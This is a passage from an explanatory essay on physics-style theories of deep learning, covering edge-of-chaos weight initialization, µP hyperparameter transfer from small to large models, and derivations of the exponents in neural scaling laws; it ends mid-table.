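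In the tests, switching off 1% of neurons (dropout) limited trainable depth to about 100 layers. Near the old critical point, dropout leaves the size of the gradients stable but makes the gradients from similar images less correlated. The trainable region shrank as ξ predicted, which suggests that this loss of correlation, rather than the size of the gradients, limited training. Schoenholz and colleagues published the prediction and the test together, so readers can't verify that the prediction came first.

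### Ten thousand layers

They ended the paper with a "somewhat bold hypothesis" that the critical point of ordinary layered networks would also govern many other designs. In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), a Google team that included Schoenholz, tested this on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter of weights at every position in an image.

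They derived the same boundary between order and chaos. They then trained convolutional networks of 10 to 600 layers on MNIST, and the trainable region again followed the curve 6ξ. They took the six from the earlier networks instead of fitting it again. The hypothesis had been in print for over a year, so this is an advance prediction, although some of the same people made and tested it.

Training networks with thousands of layers took two more steps. The condition χ₁ = 1 keeps the average squared gradient steady, but the network can still greatly stretch some directions and flatten others. Orthogonal weight matrices avoid most of this because they rotate a signal without changing its length. Xiao and colleagues trained two critical networks of 4,000 layers on MNIST. The one with orthogonal weights reached 95% accuracy after 10,000 training steps, while the one with ordinary random weights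 was still below 60% after 90,000.

The other problem was specific to images. With ordinary filters, even on the critical line, only patterns that are uniform across the image survive through many layers. Networks with these filters fitted their training images perfectly, but their test accuracy fell as they got deeper. The theory also provided a fix, which was to start each filter with all its weight at the centre so that every pattern survives equally well. With this change, networks of 10,000 layers reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 70% on CIFAR-10 for a 2,048-layer network without it. Deeper networks did not need more passes through the data to train.

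The result removed an obstacle to training very deep networks, but there was little reason to want one. Xiao and colleagues had to shrink the images early on to save computing power. Without this shrinking, a network with only 50 layers reached 89.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about as good as any tanh network they could find in the literature. Their early results suggested that test accuracy stopped improving beyond tens or hundreds of layers.

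### How much of this needed physics?

Engineers already had workable rules for setting initial weights. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published one in 2010, and Kaiming He and co-authors published another, for ReLU, in 2015. Both rules choose the size of the random weights to keep the variance of the signal constant from layer to layer. ReLU sets about half of the sums to zero, which halves the mean square, so a weight variance of 2 compensates, and this is exactly the value at which χ₁ = 1. For tanh networks whose layers all have the same width, Glorot and Bengio's rule gives a weight variance of 1 with no bias, which is where the tanh edge of chaos begins.

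A short variance argument had led to the edge of chaos without using the concepts of phases or critical points. Schoenholz and colleagues acknowledge that others had explored starting networks there, but claim that their theory also predicts the trainable depth even far from the edge and formally explains why very deep networks need to be near it. The physics also identified a line of settings where earlier work had recommended only a few points, and it handled complications such as dropout. These results improved understanding, but the variance argument was enough to choose a starting point for most networks.

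Practitioners had also found ways around the problem. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a signal can pass even if the layer would weaken it. Batch normalization, introduced in 2015, rescales a network's values during training. Late that year, a paper introduced residual networks, which are built from skip connections, and described vanishing and exploding gradients as "largely addressed" by better starting weights and normalization. So practitioners were training networks with hundreds of layers, and some with a thousand, around the time the mean-field theory appeared. Xiao and colleagues later suggested that skip connections and normalization probably also improve what a network can learn, besides making it trainable.

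### Starting conditions and what comes after

The calculation describes a network before training. It can help predict whether training will get going, but it doesn't describe which features the network will learn or how well it will do on new data. Krakauer's narrow definition of complexity would probably exclude it. Bukva and colleagues also point to a puzzle: the weights change throughout training, so it isn't obvious why their starting values should matter so much. (Some physicists claim that training itself moves networks towards criticality, which is a separate idea.)

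Being on the edge also doesn't guarantee good accuracy. Bukva and colleagues trained 100-layer networks at many points along it. At a typical learning rate, accuracy on MNIST dropped once the weight variance passed about 2.5, even though χ₁ was still 1. Large weights push the outputs of tanh neurons toward −1 or 1, where the slope is almost zero. With smaller learning rates, the drop came at larger weight variances, and on CIFAR-10 the drop was much more gradual.

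In *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, Philipp (2021) disputes that networks must be near the edge of chaos to be trained. Schoenholz and colleagues had written that arbitrarily deep networks can be trained "only sufficiently close to criticality", but they tried no learning rates below one millionth. Philipp found that strongly chaotic networks can fit their training data at very small learning rates, given enough numerical precision, although they then do badly on new data. Strongly ordered networks can do well even on new data, but only with changes to the loss and the training method.

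Philipp also objects that the phases describe the limit of infinite depth, which can mislead at practical depths. Networks with the SELU activation function are technically chaotic, but by Philipp's measure their nonlinearity grows only about 3.5% per layer. That compounds to a factor of 5.6 over 50 layers, which is harmless. In his experiments, switching from deep ReLU networks on the edge to deep SELU networks in the chaotic phase tended to reduce test error a lot. The claim that only near-critical networks can be trained therefore fails as a literal prediction, but it holds up much better as a rule for plain networks under ordinary training.

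### The edge moves in narrow networks

All of these calculations assume infinitely wide layers. In a real layer, an average over N neurons fluctuates, and researchers disagreed about whether this shifts the edge of chaos. Calculations that added corrections in powers of 1/N showed no shift at first order. In simulations, the transition occurred at a larger weight variance than the infinite-width theory predicts, and the gap shrank as the networks got wider.

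Caesar (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, explained the disagreement in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*. The calculations had averaged over many random networks, whereas the simulations followed individual ones. Suppose each layer multiplies the squared distance between two inputs by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal chance. Averaged over all networks, the squared distance stays the same. But a typical network gets about equal numbers of the two factors, and each pair multiplies to 0.99, so after 100 layers its squared distance has shrunk to about 0.6 of its starting value. A few networks with unusually many factors of 1.1 keep the mean up, but anyone who trains a single network will probably get a typical one.

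The calculations missed the shift for a second reason. At a fixed depth, a shift of order 1/N looks like an ordinary correction proportional to depth divided by width. It becomes recognizable as a moved critical point only when the depth is comparable to the width, and at such depths the series of corrections breaks down.

Caesar treats the logarithm of the squared distance as a random walk and calculates its average step as

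ln χ₁ + a₁/N,

where a₁ is a negative number that depends on the activation function and the variances. The typical distance stays constant when this step is zero, which requires χ₁ slightly above 1. For tanh networks with a bias variance of 0.05, the weight variance has to rise by 7.9/N, or about 0.12 at width 64. Simulations gave 0.14 at that width and agreed within statistical error from width 256 upwards. Since others had already seen the shift in simulations, this is an independent calculation.

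The shift matters for gradients in narrow, deep networks. In a network 64 neurons wide on the old edge, the median squared gradient falls to 8% of its output value by 96 layers below the output. On the corrected edge, it falls only to 83%. In a network 4,096 neurons wide, the same formula changes the weight variance by only 0.002.

Caesar built the correction into a starting rule called Crinit. The rule also chooses a position along the edge to suit the network's depth, and sets the first layer so that the signal has its steady size from the start. The position matters because larger differences between inputs shrink slowly even on the edge, and they shrink faster the more nonlinear the network is. Crinit allows as much nonlinearity as it can while limiting this loss to a level that Caesar found by measurement. The main test trained 100 tanh networks of width 64 per rule on MNIST, for two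 passes through the data, without skip connections or normalization:

| Starting rule | Test accuracy, 32 layers | Test accuracy, 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Default of PyTorch, a popular software library | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| LeCun's rule (weight variance 1) | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| Crinit without the 1/N correction | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| Crinit | 95.2% | 90.3% |

The gain over LeCun's rule at 96 layers is large, but nearly all of it comes from the position on the edge and the first layer. The difference between the last two rows is within the statistical error at both depths, although the correction made training slightly faster at 32 layers. Orthogonal weights helped more. At 96 layers, LeCun's rule with orthogonal weights reached 94.3%, well above Crinit with ordinary weights, and Crinit with orthogonal weights reached 95.5%.

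PyTorch's default initialization illustrates the original theory well. Its weight variance is 1/3, and the slope of tanh is never above 1, so χ₁ is at most 1/3 and 6ξ is less than six layers. At 32 layers, the networks scored the same as answering "1" for every image. PyTorch has presumably kept this default because people who train networks that deep almost always use skip connections and normalization.

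## Choosing training settings on small models for large ones

Unlike the edge-of-chaos calculations, a later infinite-width theory follows a network through training. Developers use it mainly to choose learning rates.

The best learning rate changes as a network widens. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) widened a small image classifier from 256 to 8,192 neurons per layer. The best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten, and the narrow network's best value gave very bad results in the wide one. Developers can try dozens of values on a small model, but even a few full training runs cost too much for a model with many billions of weights, so they have to guess from smaller models.

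### Frozen and learned features

In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) worked out what happens to training as the width n goes to infinity. The result depends on how the starting weights and learning rates change with n.

The output of a network is a weighted sum of n features, the values in its last hidden layer:

f = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ.

Suppose each feature has a size of about 1. Under the standard rule for starting weights, the output weights v have random signs and a size of about 1/√n, which keeps the sum at about 1 too. A gradient step on the layer below moves each feature in proportion to its output weight, by c·vᵢ, where c grows with the learning rate. The output then changes by

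c(v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²) ≈ c.

The terms in this sum don't cancel, because every feature moves in the direction that pushes the output the same way. To stop the output from blowing up, c must stay near 1 however wide the network is, so each feature moves by about 1/√n. With 10,000 features, that is 0.01. As the width goes to infinity, each feature's movement from its random starting value shrinks to zero, but the output still changes because the movements add up. The network then behaves like a linear model with fixed random features. Theorists had described this limit in 2018 and called it the neural tangent kernel regime.

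Frozen features describe modern AI poorly, because it depends on pretraining a network on one task and reusing its features on others. Yang and Hu proved that in the frozen limit, pretrained features are no more useful on a new task than random ones.

The fix is to start the output weights at a size of about 1/n. Their squares then add up to only 1/n, so c can be as large as n, and each feature can move by about 1 without blowing up the output. Yang and Hu also adjusted the first layer, which would otherwise barely change, and named the result the maximal update parametrization, or µP. ("Parametrization" here means a rule for changing starting weights and learning rates with width.)

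They considered all rules in which these settings vary as powers of n. For networks with tanh or a smoothed version of ReLU, they proved that any rule that lets the output change without diverging gives either learned features or the frozen regime, but not both. Of these rules, only µP lets every layer change as much as it can. The proof assumes a fixed number of training steps as the width goes to infinity.

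As a test, they trained word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. In the frozen limit, the embeddings of American cities and states were essentially random. In the µP limit, cities separated from states, and ordinary networks came closer to this result as they got wider.

### Widening a layer tenfold

Most developers of language models use a training algorithm called Adam, which rescales gradients so that every weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step. *Tensor Programs V* extended µP to Adam. If the hidden layers of a network grow from 256 to 2,560 neurons, the settings change as follows:

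| Weights | Starting variance, standard | Starting variance, µP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden | ÷10 | ÷10 | unchanged | ÷10 |
| Output | ÷10 | ÷100 | unchanged | ÷10 |

In the hidden layers, starting weights and updates must be scaled differently as the network gets wider. With random starting weights, a neuron's weighted inputs partly cancel, so their sum grows only as the square root of the number of inputs. Updates tend to line up with the inputs, so their effect on the sum grows in proportion to the number of inputs. If 256 inputs each have a size of 1 and each weight moves by 0.001 in the matching direction, the sum moves by 0.256. With 2,560 inputs it would move by 2.56, and dividing the learning rate by ten brings that back to 0.256. The input layer doesn't need this correction,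 because an image has the same number of pixels however wide the network is.

With these rules, the graph of loss against learning rate should approach a fixed curve as the network widens. The learning rate that gives the lowest loss then stays roughly the same, so a developer can find it using a narrow network.

### From 40 million weights to 6.7 billion

The procedure in *Tensor Programs V* is to set up the large model with µP, tune a small version of it, and copy the settings across. The team first tried this on a translation model with 40 million weights, using a small model a quarter as wide. The same computing budget allowed 64 trials on the small model or five on the full one. Over 25 repetitions of the whole search, the median translation score was 35.33 with settings copied from the small model and 35.00 with direct tuning. Without µP, copying settings from the small model made training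 diverge.

The largest test used the 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The proxy had the same depth but a width of 256 instead of 4,096, which left about 40 million weights. The team trained it 467 times with random settings, on 4 or 16 billion tokens (word fragments) instead of the 300 billion planned for the large model. The search took about 7% as much computation as the large model's training run. The same 467 runs at full width would have taken about eleven times as much computation as that training run.

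The resulting model had a loss of 1.98 on held-out text, against 2.03 for a retrained model with GPT-3's original settings. On most tests it performed about as well as the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights. But the comparison was flawed because the retrained model mistakenly used an older way of encoding word positions, and the µP model needed higher numerical precision because it kept diverging without it. The test shows that settings from a proxy can work well in a model 168 times larger, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from µP.

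Some settings did not transfer. Dropout and other settings that mainly prevent memorization depend on the amount of data, which µP ignores.

### What happens later in training

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In the usual software this fraction is ηλ, the learning rate η times a decay setting λ. When µP divides η by ten, it also weakens the decay tenfold. "Independent" weight decay avoids this by multiplying λ by ten, so the product stays the same.

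In *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to a billion weights on 20 billion tokens. Learning rates transferred well from small models to large ones with independent weight decay, but poorly with the usual kind.

They traced the difference to µP's assumption that updates line up with a layer's inputs, which held only briefly at the start of training. One reason is that each update combines a batch of examples, about a million tokens in these runs, while the layers had at most a few thousand inputs. An example's own contribution to the update lines up with it perfectly, but the contributions of the many other examples mostly don't, and together they outweigh it. If the examples were unrelated, the others' combined effect would be about 23 times as large as the example's own at a width of 2,048.

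Once the alignment disappears, wide and narrow networks should change their weights by the same proportion at each step. Over time, weight decay brings this proportion to a value that depends only on ηλ. Independent decay keeps ηλ the same at every width, so it overrides µP's scaling for most of the run. Kosson and colleagues conclude that µP mainly works as a warm-up, a period of smaller updates at the start. They got similar transfer without µP by adding an exponential warm-up, although it needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates.

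The theory correctly predicts the first part of training but not the rest, at least for these language models. The later failure is unsurprising, because the theory assumes that the width is much larger than the number of steps, and the reverse is true in real training runs.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, reached a different conclusion about which part of µP matters. They tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between µP and a standard set-up, in models of up to about a billion weights. Nearly all the benefit came from the learning rate of the embedding layer, which looks up a list of numbers for each token. This layer doesn't add up inputs across the width, so its learning rate shouldn't fall as the network widens. When it did, training became unstable. Some of their set-ups transferred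 reliably without weight decay.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because their baselines differ. Kalra and Barkeshli divided every learning rate by the width even in their "standard" networks, so the hidden layers already followed µP. Kosson and colleagues did not lower the learning rates with width in their runs without µP, so the embedding layer never learned too slowly. Kalra and Barkeshli used one random seed per setting, so their smaller effects need repeating.

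### Why a small model is wide enough

Even if an infinite-width limit is correct, a network of width 256 may not be close to it, which *Tensor Programs V* called a theoretical puzzle. The small proxy model must be wide enough for its best learning rate to have settled, but its loss must still be well above the large model's, or there would be no point in training the large one.

In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) worked out when tuning a small proxy model beats tuning the large model directly. Near its lowest point, the loss curve is roughly a parabola, so an error of b in the learning rate raises the loss roughly in proportion to b². Tuning the proxy is better if b² shrinks faster with width n than the reduction in loss still available from widening the model. If that reduction shrinks as 1/n, for example, b must shrink faster than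 1/√n.

µP alone doesn't ensure this. In one artificial task, the best learning rate was stable up to a width of several thousand and then jumped at 8,192, so a developer who relied on small models would have chosen badly. In language models, Ghosh and colleagues found that most of the fall in loss came from a few directions of weight change that were nearly the same at every width. Wider models gained mainly in the remaining directions, which had little influence on the best learning rate. They offer this as a conjecture, with supporting measurements. It suggests that transfer depends partly on the data and the training algorithm, which the scaling rules leave out.

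*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) gave the first rigorous proof of this transfer, five years after µP appeared. The proof covers only networks without nonlinear functions.

### Making networks deeper

Large models are usually deeper as well as wider, but the original theory covered only width. Later methods multiply the output of each block of layers by a factor that shrinks as the number of layers L grows, then add the result to the skip connection. Depth-µP uses a factor of 1/√L, and CompleteP uses 1/L. CompleteP's developers reported in 2025 that training settings transferred better with their method in transformers, the networks behind language models.

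*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) derives the choice of factor from theory. The right factor depends on how many transformations each block contains, and transformers have several, which favours 1/L. In tests on GPT-2-style models, the best learning rate stayed the same with CompleteP but shifted with Depth-µP. CompleteP's advantage was already known, so the derivation counts as an independent calculation.

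The evidence on depth isn't entirely consistent. Depth-µP worked well in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), which used another training algorithm. The best learning rate stayed between 0.014 and 0.016 from 8 to 24 layers, whereas without Depth-µP it fell from 0.016 to 0.008. The best loss at each depth was about the same either way, so the benefit was that finding a good learning rate took less compute. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) covered the widest range of depths so far, 3 to 192 layers, and found that the factor 1/L worked for every training algorithm tested. It also found that infinite-width rules can be inaccurate at realistic widths for newer algorithms that rescale whole weight matrices.

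### Use and credit

Developers have adopted µP more widely than any other result covered so far. Kosson and colleagues list Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A among the models whose published recipes include a variant of it. The evidence for the most prominent companies is weaker and doesn't establish whether they used µP. Meta used an internal method called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used µP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites *Tensor Programs V*, which has co-authors from OpenAI. Developers can also choose settings without any theory. DeepSeek, for example, fitted a curve to the best learning rates of small models and extrapolated it to larger ones.

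Transfer across width is an advance prediction. Practitioners knew that large models often needed lower learning rates, but nobody had shown that specific scaling rules would keep the best learning rate the same as width changed. The exponents came from theory without any fitting, and the rules for plain gradient descent were published before the transfer tests. The speed of convergence also helped, but the theory did not predict it. The assumption that updates stay aligned with their inputs throughout training is a failed prediction for the language models that Kosson and colleagues tested.

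It is less clear that complex systems science deserves the credit. Yang and Hu worked at Microsoft, and their proofs rely on probability theory, mainly the law of large numbers and the central limit theorem. But their method is recognizably mean-field. It uses one distribution to describe all the neurons in a wide layer, as the edge-of-chaos calculations do, and follows that distribution through training. With one hidden layer, µP reduces to a limit that others had already derived and called "mean field". Yang had also written about the edge of chaos with Schoenholz in 2017. Simon and colleagues include µP among the results they compare to the Reynolds number.

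µP counts as complex systems science under Newman's broad definition, with the credit shared between physics, probability and machine learning. Krakauer's definition fits µP better than it fits the edge of chaos, because µP concerns whether a network can learn structure from its data. A strict reading might still exclude µP's scaling rules, because they are the same whatever the data contain.

### Small models as stand-ins

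µP is relevant to AI safety because it makes training cheaper and more predictable. In *Tensor Programs V*, wider models trained with µP matched or beat narrower ones at almost every point in training, across widths from 256 to 32,768. If a wide model falls behind a narrow one early on, its set-up may therefore be faulty, and developers can catch the fault before spending much on the run.

µP also makes small models better stand-ins for large ones in experiments. Suppose a safety researcher finds that some unwanted behaviour grows with model size. If the larger models also had badly chosen learning rates, the researcher couldn't tell which of the two was responsible. Scaling the settings properly removes much of this doubt.

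Transfer is useful because the small and large models share a best learning rate even though they compute different functions. The shared learning rate therefore doesn't imply that the small model will behave like the large one. µP's scaling rules don't depend on a model's goals, so two models with opposite goals could follow the same rules.

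## How fast loss falls as data and models grow

Good settings help a large model train well, but developers also want to know beforehand how much better it will be than a small one. For language models, the answer has turned out to be remarkably regular. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Over a wide range of sizes, the test loss roughly follows

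L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, or floor, which remains because nobody could predict every next word of a text. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, and they shrink as power laws. Researchers call such formulas neural scaling laws.

Anyone with enough computers can fit the five constants to small models and extrapolate the curve to larger ones. This is useful but requires no theory, so we can credit a theory only if it explains why the exponents a and b have the values they do.

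### The fitted laws

In 2017 Joel Hestness and co-authors published some of the first power laws for language models, with exponents such as 0.30 and 0.36 for data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and co-authors at OpenAI found much smaller exponents, 0.076 for weights and 0.095 for data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and co-authors at DeepMind introduced the Chinchilla model in a study that found exponents of 0.34 for weights and 0.28 for data.

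Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, suggest that Kaplan's data exponent came out too small because his formula had no floor. Suppose the floor is 1.7 and a model's loss is 4.0, so the reducible part is 2.3. If that part falls with an exponent of 1/3, ten times the data cuts it to 1.07 and the loss to 2.77. Fitting the same two points without a floor gives an exponent of only 0.16. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving out the floor changed the size exponent by nearly a factor of two for Pythia, a family of open language models.

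The fits also differed on how best to use more computation. With ten times more computation, the best model under Kaplan's law would be about 5.4 times larger and trained on 1.9 times as much text, while under Hoffmann's law both would grow about 3.2 times. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced most of this difference with tiny two-layer models by changing only whether N included the embedding weights.

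Extrapolation can still work very well. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 report, the company accurately forecast that model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The credit for this belongs to careful measurement rather than complex systems science.

### Early derivations

In 2020 Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan linked the exponent to the dimension of the data. An image has thousands of pixel values, but realistic images may lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, d. A network with N weights can divide this surface into roughly N patches, each about N^(−1/d) across, and fit a linear function on each patch. The error of each fit grows as the square of the patch's width, and the loss grows as the square of the error, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d).

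The formula worked in artificial tasks where Sharma and Kaplan could control the dimension. It is hard to test on language. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions and Hoffmann's 0.34 implies about 12, so the estimated dimension depends heavily on which fit is used. Barkeshli and colleagues also object that text consists of separate tokens, which don't lie on any obvious surface.

Other theories start from unequal frequencies. In most texts a few words are very common and most are rare, roughly following a power law known as Zipf's law. Suppose the k-th most common item appears with a frequency proportional to k^(−z), and a model has learned the first K items. The share it still gets wrong is then proportional to K^(1−z). With z = 1.2, learning ten times as many items reduces the loss to 63% of its previous value. But the items can be words, facts or skills, and nobody has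 a list of the skills in a language with their frequencies. Simon and colleagues, who reviewed these theories, named only one recent paper as progress towards predicting exponents in realistic settings.

### From the statistics of text to an exponent

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculate the data exponent from two measurable properties of the text. Two of the four authors had worked on physics covered above, Surya Ganguli on the edge of chaos and Matthieu Wyart on jamming.

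The first property is how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance. The word "salt" makes "pepper" more likely a few words later but has little effect two pages on. To measure this, the team counted how often one token appears n places after another, for every pair of tokens, and subtracted the count expected by chance. The strongest remaining pattern fades roughly as n^(−β).

A limited amount of text hides the weaker correlations. Frequencies estimated from D tokens have a random error of about 1/√D, and any correlation smaller than that disappears in the noise. Setting n^(−β) equal to D^(−1/2) gives the longest distance at which D tokens reveal a pattern:

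n* = D^(1/(2β)).

The second property is how much context helps. Someone who has seen the last 20 tokens can guess the next one better than someone who has seen two. The uncertainty that still more context could remove falls as n^(−γ). If a model can use context only up to n*, its reducible loss is proportional to

(n*)^(−γ) = D^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the team measured β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325. The predicted exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88) = 0.185. Ten times as much text makes the usable context 3.7 times longer, which cuts the reducible loss to 65% of its previous value. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.265/(2 × 0.94) = 0.141.

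The derivation assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context the data make usable. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and for models that just count word sequences. They checked it in transformers for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the loss approached its floor faster than the overall formula requires, so these short contexts did not limit how fast the overall loss fell.

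### How well the formula did

The team trained transformers from scratch on datasets of many sizes. The predicted exponents were 0.185 ± 0.013 for TinyStories and 0.141 ± 0.025 for WikiText, with the ranges reflecting errors in β and γ. The measured exponents agreed with these ranges in fits to as many as the first 10 of 12 points on TinyStories and to all 8 on WikiText.

Another test used the loss at each context length n separately. These curves differ widely because a model needs more data before it can use a longer context. According to the theory, the amount of data D should scale as n^(2β) and the height of the curve as n^(−γ). When the team divided D by n^(2β) and multiplied the loss by n^γ, the curves collapsed onto one. Physicists use the same test near critical points, and it is harder to pass than matching a single slope because a whole family of curves has to match. On TinyStories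 the collapse got visibly worse when β left its error range (0.82 to 0.94) or γ left the range 0.31 to 0.34. The exception was an architecture modelled on Meta's LLaMA, whose curves collapsed better with β between 0.6 and 0.7. Those values would predict a loss exponent of 0.23 to 0.27, but the measured loss still fitted 0.185, and the team did not explain the discrepancy.

Cagnetta and colleagues say their theory has no free parameters. They didn't adjust a constant to make the slopes match, which is an advance on earlier theories, but the two inputs involved some choices.

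The team couldn't find γ by counting, because there are far too many possible contexts, so they estimated it by measuring how loss fell with context length in the model trained on the most text. This isn't circular, because γ describes how loss falls as the context grows, while the prediction is about how it falls as the dataset grows. Different architectures gave consistent values, as did a method that counts sequences without a neural network. However, a forecaster would have to train a good model on a large dataset before predicting how loss falls with data, which makes the forecast much less useful.

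For WikiText, correlations follow one power law at short distances and another at long ones. The team estimated β from distances up to about 32 tokens because the usable context in their experiments fell in that range. This is reasonable, but the exponent should change once the usable context gets longer. All their tests reached only a few tens of tokens, while current models accept 100,000 or more. With β = 0.94, extending the usable context from 30 to 100,000 tokens would take about four million times as much text.

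The floor may also matter. The derivation is for the reducible loss, but the collapse rescales the whole loss, including its floor, and the team compared the predicted slope with the whole loss too. If the floor is not small, the measured exponents and γ could all be too low by similar amounts. The theory would still agree with its own tests, but its exponents would not be comparable with those from fits that subtract the floor. (This is an inference from the formulas, and nobody seems to have checked it on these datasets.)

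The exponent counts as an independent calculation, subject to the reservation about γ. The collapse is closer to an advance prediction, although the theory and the test appeared together. Unlike the edge of chaos, this result would clearly count as complex systems science even under Krakauer's definition.

### Does language sit at a critical point?

Power-law correlations often indicate that a physical system is at its critical point, but those in language may have a simpler explanation. Henry Lin and Max Tegmark worked it out, and Kühn and Rosenow (2026) later studied it in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*. A document is a kind of tree that branches into sections, paragraphs, sentences and words. The path between two words runs up to their common ancestor and down again, and its length grows only as the logarithm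 of their distance in the text. If correlations shrink by a fixed factor at each step along the path, they fall as a power of the distance. For example, if every doubling of the distance adds one level to the tree and every level halves the correlation, the correlation between words n apart falls as 1/n.

Kühn and Rosenow generated sequences of 1,024 tokens from an artificial grammar with this hierarchical structure and varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random each choice is. The power law held at every temperature they tried, so the exponent β can come from hierarchy alone, without tuning the temperature to a special value.

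### Exponents that ignore the data

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, take almost the opposite view from Cagnetta and colleagues. They argue that the loss of a large, well-trained language model is

L = E + c₁/t^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ,

where t is training time (the sum of the learning rates over all steps), m is the width and ℓ is the number of layers. Changing the data or details of the architecture changes the coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃ but leaves the exponents alone. They call this a hypothesis that still needs verification. Each term has its own mechanism.

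The time term comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The right token is often nearly certain, and softmax gives it a probability near 1 only if the scores are spread far apart. When the model ranks the tokens correctly, most of its loss comes from cases where the top two scores are nearly tied. Doubling the spread, s, halves the share of these near ties, so the loss is proportional to 1/s. Training increases s at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, and therefore to 1/s². As a result, s grows with training time t as t^(1/3), and the loss falls as t^(−1/3).

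Liu and colleagues derived this from a standard expansion in statistical physics, with 1/s as the temperature. When they fitted Pythia models with the exponent left free, they got a value close to 1/3. The spread of the scores also grew roughly as t^(1/3) at first, but then it stopped growing while the loss kept falling at the same rate. They attribute the later fall to weights that rotate rather than grow, but acknowledge that their solvable model can't explain why rotation would also give 1/3, so the exponent for that part of training has been measured but not derived.

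The width term comes from superposition. A model represents each word or concept, called a feature, as a direction in a space of m dimensions, where m is the model's width. At most m directions can be perpendicular, but many more fit if they overlap slightly. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out that two typical directions have a squared overlap of about 1/m. An active feature disturbs the others by about that much. With 1,000 dimensions the squared overlap is about 0.001, and doubling the width halves it.

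They tested this in a small artificial model with 10,240 features and an adjustable degree of superposition. When superposition was strong, the loss fell roughly as 1/m whether the feature frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line. When it was weak, the model ignored the rarest features, and the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did, as in the older theories. The data still mattered under strong superposition, because the exponent rose above 1 when the frequencies fell steeply enough. Four families of open language models showed strong superposition and matched the 1/m law.

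The depth term has the weakest theory. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), Gore's group reports that most layers make similar small corrections, so their errors average out. Averaging ℓ independent estimates reduces the squared error as 1/ℓ. A different toy calculation, in which layers approximate a smooth process, gives 1/ℓ³, and the group chose between the two by looking at trained models. They say they can't rule out other mechanisms. A follow-up from October, *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026), notes that the averaging account doesn't explain why the layers are similar, and looks for the cause in attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens.

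A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ weights. If width and depth grow in proportion, both are proportional to N^(1/3), so the part of the loss that depends on size falls as N^(−1/3). Data and size then have the same exponent, and the best use of extra computation is to increase both in the same proportion, as Hoffmann found. With ten times the computation, the reducible loss falls to 68% of its previous value.

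### How good are the fits?

Liu and Gore fitted their formula to three sets of published models. Farseer, the newest, comes from a separate team. They fixed the exponents for the main fits, then let them vary as a check:

| Models | Runs used | Exponents when free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 4 models | time 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | 235 of 245 | data 0.34 ± 0.01, width 0.87 ± 0.06, depth 0.97 ± 0.20 |
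| Farseer | 324 of 404 | data 0.349 ± 0.009, size 0.30 ± 0.01 |

These exponents are close to the theory, but not all are within their errors. The width exponent is about two standard errors below 1, and Farseer's size exponent is about three below 1/3. Liu and Gore left out the Chinchilla runs with the least data and the Farseer runs with the highest loss, because they expect the formula to hold only after enough training. They chose how many to leave out by minimizing the uncertainty of the fitted coefficients. The rule is sensible, but it may favour points that suit the formula. Pythia has too few model sizes to show much about the effects of width and depth.

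The measured exponents are also less certain than their small errors suggest. Fits to the same Chinchilla experiments gave data exponents of 0.28 in the original paper, 0.37 in a replication and 0.34 in Liu and Gore's work. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each model size separately, the average was 0.41. A prediction of 1/3 falls within this range, but so would 0.3 or 0.4.

The time and width exponents were calculated independently, but the depth exponent is an after-the-fact explanation because its mechanism was chosen using data from trained models.

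### Early and late training

The two theories make very different forecasts for the same extra data:

| Theory | Exponent | Reducible loss left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve it |
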